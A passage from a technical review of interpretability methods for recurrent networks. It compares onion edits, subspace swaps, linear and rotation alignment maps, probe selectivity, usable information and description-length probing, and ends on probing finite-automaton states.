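The schedule of scales has the same form as in the onion probe. Csordás and colleagues trained the token vectors $e$ and the vectors $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ from scratch on a frozen GRU. The edit replaces one token at a time, and on 64-entry networks it gives the right sequence in 87% of cases. An edit that did nothing would score about 3%, since the random new token occasionally matches the old one.

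The number of trained parameters doesn't explain the edit's advantage over DAS, which has more of them. With 64 entries per vector, the edit's 30 token vectors and four scale vectors contain 2,176 numbers. DAS has 2,016 degrees of freedom in its 64-dimensional rotation and 640 scores for assigning dimensions, for a total of 2,656.

As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, and accuracy fell to 21%. The edit still depends on position in this setting, because the scale becomes $g + b + j$. If training sets $g + b$ to −10, for example, the scales run from −9 at the first position to −1 at the ninth, so the edit shrinks from one position to the next, but only in equal steps. The low score is therefore evidence that equal steps do not fit the code. A schedule with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which applies the same edit at every position, would have shown how much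 position matters.

The onion edit is less closely tied to the network than a swap is. A swap takes its replacement from a state that the GRU itself computed for another input, whereas the onion edit writes in a vector from a learned table and uses no source state. Csordás and colleagues prove that the onion edit is equivalent to an interchange intervention, but in a feature space built from that same table. They acknowledge that the meaning of these features lies outside the GRU.

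### Onion edits on networks that are not onions

The onion edit also succeeds in 94% of cases on the 1,024-entry networks, whose gates and single-token swaps both indicate a separate subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this is possible because the gates in every network start open and close in order as the sequence goes on. The edit has separate scale parameters for each entry, so it can combine fast and slow schedules to roughly imitate gates that close at different steps, but it can't reproduce a sharp closing.

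A rough imitation is probably good enough because the GRU outputs whichever symbol scores highest. If an edit meant for position 4 slightly disturbs the entries for position 5, the GRU usually still outputs the same fifth token.

A high score for the onion edit therefore doesn't show that a network uses an onion code, and neither does the onion probe's success. The case that the small networks use one rests on onion edits succeeding where both kinds of subspace swap fail.

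The networks without feedback allow a comparison at the same size, which the main experiment lacks. With 64 entries, removing feedback lowers the onion edit from 87% to 41% and raises the token-pair swap from 1% to 95%. So the onion edit does not work on just any small GRU. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the paper that the small networks with feedback arrange their tokens by scale. It does not establish that each token has a single direction shared across positions, because the scale parameters differ between entries. If some entries shrink faster than others, the vector for a "b" changes direction as well as length from one position to the next.

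Momeni and colleagues tested that possibility on the LSTM that repeats English words. They replaced one phoneme in the joined hidden and cell vectors and checked whether the frozen decoder produced the intended word. They compared the onion schedule with one in which the scale only decays, and with a spiral,

$$\phi(p) = R(p)\,s(p).$$

Here $s(p)$ is the decaying scale at position $p$. The matrix $R(p)$ groups the entries into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to $p$, at a learned rate. The spiral edit produced the right word more often than either the onion edit or a version of the subspace swap. It used fewer scale parameters than the onion edit (896 against 1,024), and a further control indicated that the gain came from the rotation.

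Momeni and colleagues also found that edits failed more often when the intended word broke the sound patterns of English. The network could repeat those words when it received them as normal input, so the failures came from the edit. The vector a phoneme adds seems to depend partly on which phonemes usually surround it, and a table with one vector per phoneme can't capture this dependence.

### Tokens that a probe can read but a swap cannot replace

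In the 256-entry networks with feedback, a linear probe recovers 89% of whole sequences, but swapping single-token subspaces succeeds in only 18% of cases. In the 64-entry networks without feedback, the figures are 89% for the probe and 37% for the swap. Replacing half the tokens at once is a harsh test, which may explain part of the gap, but a linear probe and a rotation also rely on different properties of the state.

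Suppose that a state stores two tokens, each +1 or −1, as

$$h = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_2).$$

A linear probe reads both perfectly. The second token is the second entry, and the first token is the first entry minus the second. Now try to replace the second token by swapping the second entry:

| | First token | Second token | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +1 | −1 | (0, −1) |
| Source | −1 | +1 | (0, 1) |
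| Wanted | +1 | +1 | (2, 1) |
| After the swap | −1 | +1 | (0, 1) |

The swap has changed both tokens. The second token contributes to both entries, so replacing it correctly requires changing each entry by 2. Rotating the state first does not help, because a rotation reads and writes along the same directions and can separate the tokens only if their vectors are at right angles. Here the first token's vector is (1, 0) and the second's is (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A probe only has to read, so it can use any direction that cancels the other tokens.

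Such an overlap between neighbouring tokens would fit the results at size 256. In the pair test, the source and base have the same neighbours, so anything the swap copies from them is already correct. In the single-token test, a neighbour often differs, and the swap then copies part of the wrong token. The tokens might also be impossible to separate with any linear map if each token's vector depended on the token before it, as a GRU's update allows. Csordás and colleagues used only rotations, so their results don't distinguish between the two cases.

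Overlapping storage also occurs in networks trained on other tasks. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) reports that recurrent networks trained on working-memory tasks develop slot-like subspaces for remembered objects, but the slots share the same units and may overlap.

Swaps can thus fail even when the state is fully linearly decodable, so the 18% does not show that the 256-entry networks store their tokens non-linearly.

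### Edited states that no input produces

Swaps can also create states that the network never reaches by itself. In the two-token example, if the base is (2, 1) and the source is (0, −1), swapping the second entry gives (2, −1), which no pair of tokens produces. Training never shaped the network's response to this state, so it could output almost anything, including the token that the hypothesis predicts.

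Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping coordinates creates states outside the natural distribution for almost any shape that the natural states form. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, swapping one coordinate between the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) can give (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They also found experimentally that DAS and two other common kinds of intervention moved language models' states away from the natural distribution.

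Such a shift is harmless if later computations don't depend on the direction the state moved in. In other cases it can activate a pathway that is normally inactive, and the network may then give the predicted output for a reason unrelated to how it normally works. The edit can also change behaviour that the test doesn't measure. To reduce the risk, the paper adds a term to the alignment's training objective that keeps edited states close to natural ones.

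The repeat task allows an unusually direct check of an edit because the expected sequence is an ordinary input, so one could run the GRU on it and compare the resulting state with the edited one. Csordás and colleagues report only the output after each edit, so it is unknown whether their onion edits reproduce the state the GRU would have computed or a different one that leads to the same tokens.

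### Number variables in GRUs and LSTMs

A rotation is a restrictive alignment map. Grant and colleagues compared it with a general linear map on networks that had learned to match quantities. Each sequence begins with 1 to 20 demonstration tokens, followed by a trigger token. The network must then produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens, followed by an end token. The multi-object version has three kinds of demonstration token and a separate response token. The same-object version uses a single token for both demonstration and response, so the network has to track whether it is reading or responding.

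Two simple programs solve the task. The up-down program keeps one count, which rises during the demonstration and falls during the response, and stops when the count returns to zero. It also keeps a phase variable that records which part of the sequence it is in. The up-up program counts demonstration and response tokens separately and stops when the two counts are equal.

The networks, mostly with 128-entry states, solved the task with over 99% accuracy before the analysis began. Grant and colleagues then swapped variables between sequences, at randomly chosen steps, using two kinds of map:

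$$\text{rotation: } z = Qh, \qquad \text{linear: } z = X(h + b).$$

The matrix $X$ only has to be invertible, unlike $Q$, which preserves all lengths and angles. $X$ can therefore stretch and shear the state, which lets it separate variables whose vectors are not at right angles. After the chosen part of $z$ was swapped, the inverse map converted $z$ back and the network continued from the result. In the two-token example, $z = (h_1 - h_2,\; h_2)$ gives $(x_1, x_2)$. Swapping the second entry of $z$ and converting back gives (2, 1), the intended state.

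The table gives the interchange-intervention accuracies for the GRUs, in which Grant and colleagues swapped 16 or 64 dimensions, whichever worked better.

| Variable | Multi-object, rotation | Multi-object, linear | Same-object, rotation | Same-object, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-down: count | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Up-down: phase | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Up-up: demonstration count | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
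| Up-up: response count | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.98 |

With rotations, the multi-object GRUs match the up-down program well and the up-up program poorly. The same-object GRUs match neither. With a linear map, one can change a count variable in these networks successfully 99% of the time, but a researcher who tried only rotations might conclude that they have no such variable.

To look for an explanation, Grant and colleagues examined the two directions along which the states of a same-object GRU vary most. During the demonstration, the state advances along a line. At the trigger, it jumps back to the start of a parallel line and advances again in the same direction, with a speed and stopping point that depend on the count. This movement resembles neither program. Grant and colleagues claim only that separate count and phase variables can be recovered from the same-object GRUs by an invertible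 linear map and changed with predictable results, not that these GRUs have such variables in the way that the multi-object ones do.

The linear map is also less informative about which program a network follows, because it fits both. The up-down count is the difference between the two up-up counts, so a linear map can compute it from them. During the response phase, the up-down count isn't enough to recover the two up-up counts, because three remaining tokens could mean 5 minus 2 or 12 minus 9. The 92% for the up-up counts in multi-object GRUs therefore suggests that the state retains more than the remaining count.

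A linear map cannot make every program fit, though non-linear maps are more permissive. As a negative check, Grant and colleagues wrote a third program inspired by the two parallel lines, in which progress runs over a fixed interval and the size of each step depends on the count. In one same-object GRU, a rotation reached 58% for the program's progress variable and a linear map reached 89%. In a multi-object GRU, the linear map reached 72%. These scores are below those for the up-down count, but 89% is high for a negative baseline, which makes a linear fit of 92% less impressive.

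Rotations worked better on LSTMs trained on the same tasks. On the up-down count, LSTMs reached 99% in the multi-object version and 96% in the same-object version, where GRUs reached only 37%. Grant and colleagues applied the maps to the LSTMs' joined hidden and cell vectors, and do not establish why the two architectures differ. Among multi-object GRUs, rotations worked better in larger states. Grant and colleagues suggest that two variables are more likely to lie at right angles when there are more dimensions, which would also fit the rise in single-token swap success with state size on the repeat task.

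*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) makes the swap between two separately trained networks, each with its own rotation. The method showed that recurrent networks with the same architecture can encode numbers differently depending on the task. It was applied to several number tasks, including ones that require a remainder or a rounded count.

A successful swap does not guarantee that a linear probe could read the count. The map isolates a set of dimensions, but the count can follow any curve within them, as long as the network can use it. Grant and colleagues also tried linear maps that swap a single dimension, where the count has to lie along a line. Accuracy for the count was 94% in the multi-object GRUs and 68% in the same-object ones. When they plotted this dimension for a 20-entry LSTM trained on the multi-object version, the value changed by nearly the same amount with each demonstration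 token, so an ordinary linear regression could read the count from it.

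## How powerful a decoder can be before its success stops being evidence

Grant and colleagues' linear maps recovered counts that rotations had missed, but they also reached 89% on a program written as a negative baseline. Probes have the same trade-off, because a weak probe can miss information that the network stores and uses, while a strong one can compute the answer itself from other information in the state. For example, suppose we number the 30 symbols of the repeat task and train a decoder to tell whether the numbers in a sequence have an even sum. A strong enough decoder could recover the tokens and add their numbers, although the GRU never computed the sum.

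A powerful decoder is less of a problem when the target is the tokens themselves. The tokens are random and the decoder's only input is the state, so it can't get whole sequences right unless the state contains them. As with the onion probe, though, its success gives little evidence of how the state arranges the tokens.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, and trained probes on its first LSTM layer to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of these tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

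A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by more than 21 points on random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags may come from its capacity. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units made the MLP far more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, did not consistently help.

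Control accuracy also depends on the network. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second LSTM layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes each word's identity easier to read, which helps a probe memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting a language model reached 74.5% on random tags, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper had led to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes this to the assumption that random labels measure only the probe. A network that stores the words clearly can make the labels easy to learn even if it doesn't store the labels themselves.

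The repeat task needs a different control. Random labels for the 30 symbols would mostly just rename them, and random labels for whole sequences would leave every probe guessing on new sequences. An alternative is to give a random label to each of the 900 possible pairs of neighbouring symbols. To succeed on new sequences, a probe would have to recover both symbols and look up the label for the pair. A linear probe that reads each position from its own subspace can only add a score for one symbol to a score for the other, so it would mostly fail. An MLP that succeeded would be strong enough to compute functions of the tokens that the GRU does not represent.

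A probe can also score well by detecting a state's position in the sequence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes trained to predict which hidden states would succeed when patched into another run of a language model. States from early in the chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

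Many targets in recurrent networks change steadily with time, so a probe that seems to recover the target may only be recovering the time step. If a GRU counts every token it reads, for example, its count always equals the number of steps so far. Shuffling the counts among sequences at the same step would then change nothing, and no probe could distinguish the count from the step number. A task in which some tokens don't add to the count would make it possible to distinguish them.

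### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for weak probes. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$, the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

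$H(T)$ and $H(T \mid R)$ are the uncertainty about the label before and after $R$ is known. The probe's cross-entropy, $H_q(T \mid R)$, is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it assigns to the correct label. It is never lower than $H(T \mid R)$, so $H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$ is a lower bound on the information $R$ contains about the label, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. For nine random tokens, $H(T)$ is $9\log_2 30$, or about 44 bits. If one probe has a cross-entropy of 30 bits and another has 1 bit, the state contains at least 43 bits about the sequence, of which the weaker probe recovers only about 14.

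Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer. They also object to choosing probes by selectivity. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so this criterion favours probes that are bad at memorising.

Pimentel and colleagues show that mutual information reveals little about the network. If every sentence gives a different set of vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. The same applies to recurrent networks, because in exact arithmetic even an untrained GRU almost certainly gives every sequence a different state. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish a trained GRU from an untrained one, or an onion code from one that uses separate subspaces. Pimentel and colleagues accept that mutual information has this limit and conclude that the field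 needs a definition of how easily information can be extracted, but they do not supply one.

In their own experiments, they compared BERT, a transformer whose vectors depend on context, with fixed word vectors in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 deep MLPs and kept the best. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech as the fixed ones do, but the estimates for BERT were lower in six languages, so even these strong probes failed to extract some of the information. In Turkish, for example, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT's vectors, compared with 0.23 for the fixed ones.

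### Information that a limited decoder can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the choice of decoder part of the definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of decoders that an observer may use. Then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],$$
$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

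The first line is the lowest average loss a permitted decoder can achieve when predicting $Y$ from $X$. The usable information is the improvement over the best prediction made without $X$, where $\varnothing$ marks the missing input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible decoder, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear regressions with a fixed error variance, the usable information equals the variance that the best regression explains, up to the choice of units.

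In the one-number onion code, $h = x_1 + 0.4x_2$, the state determines the second token, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. But the best linear probe with a softmax output can use only about 0.1 bits of it. If a decoder first subtracts the first token, the remainder is $0.4x_2$, and a linear probe can use the full bit.

Subtracting the first token therefore increased the usable information, which cannot happen with mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything in the original, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it until someone decrypts it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the same idea to neural representations, noting that a highly non-linear code can have high total information but low usable information.

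The 1% and 97% probe scores on small GRUs don't conflict, because they measure information that different decoders can use. Which set of decoders to choose depends on the question. The GRU's own output phase, including feedback, is the natural choice for studying what the GRU can use, while the linear probe is the natural choice for studying what a researcher can read with a linear tool.

### The cost of describing a probe

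Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how well it performs. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. She sends him the labels in as few bits as possible by using a probe to predict them, and he also needs a description of the probe. The total length of her message is

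$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[-\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\big].$$

The distribution $\alpha$ over the probe's weights $\theta$ is fixed before training, and training produces the distribution $\beta$. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the trained probe, and the second is the number needed to encode whatever the probe fails to predict about the labels $y_i$ from the states $x_i$.

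Another version, the online code, avoids describing the weights. Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels without a probe, which takes $\log_2 K$ bits for each label if there are $K$ possibilities. She and Bob both train a probe on that block and use it to encode the next, then retrain on everything sent so far:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

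A probe that learns from a few examples can encode the later blocks in few bits. If two probes reach the same final accuracy but one needs a hundred times as many examples, that one will produce a longer message.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a large MLP. On the first LSTM layer, its accuracy was 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the messages took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, or 96 and 515 with the online code. On ELMo's input layer, where a word's vector does not depend on its context, accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the message was still shorter for the real tags (163 kilobits against 267).

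Description length could help to compare the states of different GRUs, for which Csordás and colleagues give only accuracies. But it doesn't count the probe's design, which the sender and receiver agree on beforehand. The onion probe has a loop of guessing and subtracting built in, so a short description length might reflect the researchers' hypothesis as much as the state. It is safer to compare description lengths for one probe design across several networks than for several designs on one network.

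### Maps that fit any network to any algorithm

Even an intervention that successfully changes what a network does is not enough evidence of the algorithm it uses if the alignment map can be any invertible function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under five assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some such map aligns the two with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

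They assume that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can. At every layer, different inputs must lead to different hidden states, and for each possible output there must be a state that produces it. The network must also already solve the task and have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Because every input has its own state, an unrestricted map can work as a lookup table. It identifies the input from the state, computes the algorithm's variables for that input and places them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map only has to return a state from which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

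In the repeat task, one could change the third token by using the GRU itself to decode the whole sequence, replacing the token, running the GRU on the new sequence and swapping the resulting state for the old one. This edit works whenever the GRU can repeat both sequences, whether it stores them in an onion code, separate subspaces or any other arrangement, so its success is not evidence of which one the GRU uses.

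The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether one could be trained. They used reversible neural networks as non-linear maps and compared them with the linear maps of DAS. In one experiment, small networks received two pairs of vectors and had to answer "yes" if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, accuracy fell in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were harder to locate there, but with non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

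Another experiment used Pythia, a family of transformer language models. After a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar", the model reads "Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size tested, even though these models could not do the task and so did not meet the theorem's last assumption.

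In the largest model (410 million parameters), an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task at about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance and approached perfect only when the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues consider this suggestive evidence for linear representations, but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

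The trained maps had low accuracy on test sentences containing names that were absent from their training data. In the task with four vectors, accuracy for an algorithm that stored the whole first vector stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the non-linear maps lacked the capacity. The choice of map still matters in practice, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

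### How narrow the onion probe is

The onion probe is much more restricted than the maps in the theorem. For a 64-entry state, its schedule of scales has 256 numbers and its 30 token vectors have 1,920 in total. Its most flexible part is the MLP that identifies each token, whose width Csordás and colleagues do not report. The MLP would have about 6,000 weights with 64 hidden units and about 95,000 with 1,000. The linear probe has 17,550 weights, so it may well be larger than the onion probe. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to what a decoder can do.

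The MLP can't treat each of the nine positions as a separate problem. The probe uses the same MLP at every step, with no input indicating which position comes next, so the MLP has to work from what the earlier subtractions have left. The test on unseen sequences also rules out a lookup table, as it does for the GRU.

New sequences are still a weaker test than new names were for the Pythia maps, because the probe has seen every symbol at every position during training. A stricter test would remove, for example, every sequence with "b" in seventh place from the probe's training data. A probe designed for an onion code could learn the vector for "b" from other positions and the scale for seventh place from other symbols, so it should still decode the missing combination. An ordinary linear probe could not, because it would have no examples to learn the weights for that combination from. Csordás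 and colleagues did not run this test.

The theorem is even less relevant to the onion edit, which has no MLP. For a given position and pair of symbols, the edit adds the same vector whatever the rest of the sequence contains. It therefore can't tailor its change to the whole input, as an unrestricted map can.

So neither result is an instance of what Sutter and colleagues warn about. The onion probe has a more ordinary weakness, which is that it also scores highly on GRUs that store tokens in separate subspaces. An untrained GRU would be a useful extra control. Its update gates start near one half, so the newest token has the largest share of the state, whereas the onion probe has to extract the oldest token first. A high score there would mean that much of the probe's accuracy came from the MLP rather than from what the GRU had learned.

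### Choosing the right target

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong target. The best-known example comes from the Othello transformer mentioned earlier, which Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg probed in 2023. Lee and colleagues report that relabelling the discs from black and white to "mine" and "yours" raised the accuracy of linear probes from at most 75% to 99% (at the fourth of the model's seven layers).

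Describing a disc by its colour differs from describing it by whether it belongs to the player about to move only in whose turn it is. Let $m$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $p$ be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when $mp = 1$ and white when $mp = -1$. If a state stores $m$ and $p$ in two entries, a linear probe can recover $m$ perfectly. The colour is the product of the two entries, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. If the combinations are equally common, ordinary training would not find even that solution, because neither entry alone is correlated with the colour.

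Something similar could happen with the repeat task. Suppose a network shifts its stored tokens along by one place whenever a new token arrives. The first token of a six-token sequence would end up in the sixth place of the state, and the first token of a nine-token sequence in the ninth. A single linear probe for "the first token" would fail, but a probe for "the sixth token from the end" would work, because that token would always be in the same place. Training separate probes for each sequence length would be an easy way to check for this shifting, though it is unlikely to explain the 1% score, since the onion edit indexes positions from the start and succeeds in 87% of cases on the same networks.

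Changing the probe's target also adds power to the decoder. Relabelling the discs requires multiplying colour by turn, a non-linear step that the researcher performs before training the probe. This is harmless for a single, well-motivated relabelling. If someone tried hundreds and reported only the best, a high score would be much weaker evidence.

### An order of tests for a recurrent state

Even with the right target, a probe does not show how to edit a state, so claims about reading and editing need separate evidence. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) stresses that the weights that read a feature and the vector that changes it are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. In the earlier two-token state $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_2)$, for example, the weights (1, −1) read the first token, but changing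 that token alone requires moving the state along (1, 0).

Together, these papers support roughly the following order:

| Test | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Check that the output depends on the information and that the state is its only route (for an LSTM, include both vectors) | If the output is correct, that the information is absent |
| Fit linear probes to single tokens, with the state rescaled and several plausible targets | If they succeed, that reading the state requires a non-linear decoder; if they fail, easy linear access to those targets |
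| Repeat the probes on untrained networks, with random labels and with labels shuffled within each step | Success due to memorising, elapsed time or the architecture alone |
| Make the decoder stronger in stages and record how many examples it needs | That a failure came only from a decoder that was slightly too weak |
| Fit a decoder designed for one hypothesis, leave out some combinations of symbol and position, and try it on networks with a different code | Lookup tables and decoders that fit every code |
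| Edit the state with the most restricted map that works, and try the same kind of map on untrained networks | That the network ignores the information, or that the map supplied the algorithm |
| Compare the edited state with the one the network computes for the intended sequence | Edits that work only through states the network never reaches |

Linear probes come early because they take little compute and are the least able to compute the answer themselves. If they fail, later tests are needed to tell whether the code is non-linear, the target was badly chosen, or the probe was poorly fitted. Editing comes after decoding because a researcher needs some idea of where a token is stored before trying to replace it.

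For the small GRUs, Csordás and colleagues did not report scores for untrained networks, accuracies for single tokens or a comparison between edited and natural states. Other researchers could produce all three results with the published code.

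## Tasks whose correct internal state is known: automata, counters and belief states

A linear probe can fail because the researcher gave it the wrong target, as with the black and white discs in the Othello transformer. This is much less likely on tasks where theory determines what any perfect solver must track, such as recognising strings that obey a rule, checking that two counts match, or predicting the next output of a random source. Linear readouts have recovered the internal state far better on these tasks than in small GRUs that repeat sequences, with some exceptions.

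### The states of a finite automaton

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its definition consists of a set of states $Q$, an alphabet $\Sigma$, a start state $q_0$, a set $F$ of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol. The set of strings it accepts is a regular language.

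This two-state automaton accepts strings with an even number of b's:

| Current state | Next state after a | Next state after b |
|---|---|---|
| Even (start, accepting) | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

On "abbab" it passes through even, odd, even, even and odd, so it rejects the string.

Many automata can accept the same language, but only one has the fewest states. For any two states of this minimal automaton, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. For example, adding one b leads to rejection from the even state and acceptance from the odd one. A network that classifies every string correctly must therefore have different hidden states after two strings that lead to different states of the minimal automaton. However, the hidden states that correspond to different automaton states may not be linearly separable, and a linear probe tests whether they are.

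For the even-odd language, the network's output layer is a linear probe for the automaton's state. Larger automata are a better test. Suppose a network must accept strings in which the number of b's is a multiple of three. The output layer doesn't have to distinguish remainders of 1 and 2, since both mean rejection, but the network must distinguish them to process later symbols correctly.

### Decoders that recovered only merged states

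In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) generated about 500 random regular languages, with minimal automata of up to 14 states, and trained a recurrent network to recognise each one. They recorded the hidden state after every symbol and trained decoders to identify the automaton's state from it. Two of the decoders, logistic regression and a support vector machine, were linear. The others were MLPs of various sizes and a nonlinear support vector machine.

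Linear and non-linear decoders showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy, which was "in general not very high" and fell as the automata grew. When all the decoders do equally badly, the hidden state is more likely to barely distinguish the automaton's states than to encode them non-linearly. On the repeat task, by contrast, the linear probe failed on small GRUs but the stronger decoders succeeded.

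Michalenko and colleagues then looked for distinctions that the networks did preserve. At each step, they merged the two automaton states whose merger most improved the decoder's accuracy, until only two groups were left. Any merge makes decoding easier because it leaves fewer possible answers, so they compared their method with random merging. Their method needed fewer merges to reach 90% accuracy. The merged states often had similar roles. For example, in a language of simple email addresses, the first merges joined states that read the same kind of letter sequence at different places in the address.

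A perfectly accurate network could not merge states of a minimal automaton, because for any two states, some continuation requires different answers. One test language consists of an optional run of at least three digits from 4 to 6, then a 3, then at least one more digit from 4 to 6. The network merged the state for the run before the 3 with the state for the run after it, although it should reject "456" and accept "3456".

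The training data probably explain this merge. To make strings for the network to reject, Michalenko and colleagues swapped or shuffled the characters of accepted strings, so every training string in this language contained exactly one 3. The training set therefore did not include "456" as a complete string, or any string with a second 3. A network can classify all such strings correctly while treating both runs alike. The minimal automaton is the right target for a network that has learned the full language, but fitting this training set perfectly does not require distinguishing all of the automaton's states.

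### Linear separation in 1,350 networks

*On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues, 2023) found that automaton states were usually easy to separate. The study used 59 languages, mostly from randomly generated automata with up to 12 states. Some automata gave one of several outputs in each state instead of only accepting or rejecting. The networks were LSTMs, GRUs and simple (Elman) recurrent networks with either $\tanh$ or ReLU. Each network trained on 50,000 random words of up to 15 symbols, and the target was perfect validation accuracy for three passes in a row. The analysis covers the 1,350 of 1,416 networks that classified at least 80% of further test words correctly.

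For each network, two linear classifiers were fitted to about 10,000 hidden states labelled with the automaton's state. For LSTMs, the classifiers took the hidden and cell vectors joined together as input.

| Classifier and networks | Networks with perfect separation |
|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis, all types | 1,003 of 1,350 (74%) |
| Logistic regression, all types | 1,235 of 1,350 (91%) |
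| Both methods, GRUs only | 278 of 313 (about 88%) |

Linear discriminant analysis calculates boundaries from each group's average and a spread it assumes all groups share. Logistic regression searches for boundaries directly, which probably explains why it succeeded more often. Muškardin and colleagues also measured ambiguity, which is 0 when each predicted group contains only one kind of state and 1 when each contains all kinds equally. Even with logistic regression, ambiguity was highest on average in ReLU networks and reached 0.935 in the worst single network of any type.

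The size of the networks may have made linear separation easier, because each layer had at least as many units as the automaton had transitions (combinations of a state and a symbol). Muškardin and colleagues describe how to build a simple recurrent network by hand with one unit per transition. For the even-odd language it has four units, and at each step the unit for the latest transition is near 1 and the others are near −1. The automaton is in the odd state if the latest transition was "even, read b" or "odd, read a". Adding the values of these two units gives about 0 in the odd state and about −2 in the even state, so a linear probe can read the state perfectly.

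In the network's own update, $h_t = \tanh(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1})$, the old state can affect the new one only through the weighted sums $Uh_{t-1}$. A single unit could not update the parity in one step, because the new parity is odd when either the old parity is odd or the new symbol is b, but not both, and no flat boundary separates those cases from the rest. Storing the latest transition solves this problem.

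Because this layout has one unit per transition, a linear probe could read any grouping of the transitions, whether or not it matched the automaton's states. The trained networks differed from the hand-built one, but they also spread each automaton state over several clusters. When Muškardin and colleagues grouped the hidden states without labels, using one cluster per automaton state, the clusters matched the automaton perfectly in only 49 of the 1,350 networks. With eight clusters per state, they matched perfectly in 783. Perfect linear separation therefore doesn't show that a network has a single compact region for each automaton state.

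### Why the two results differ

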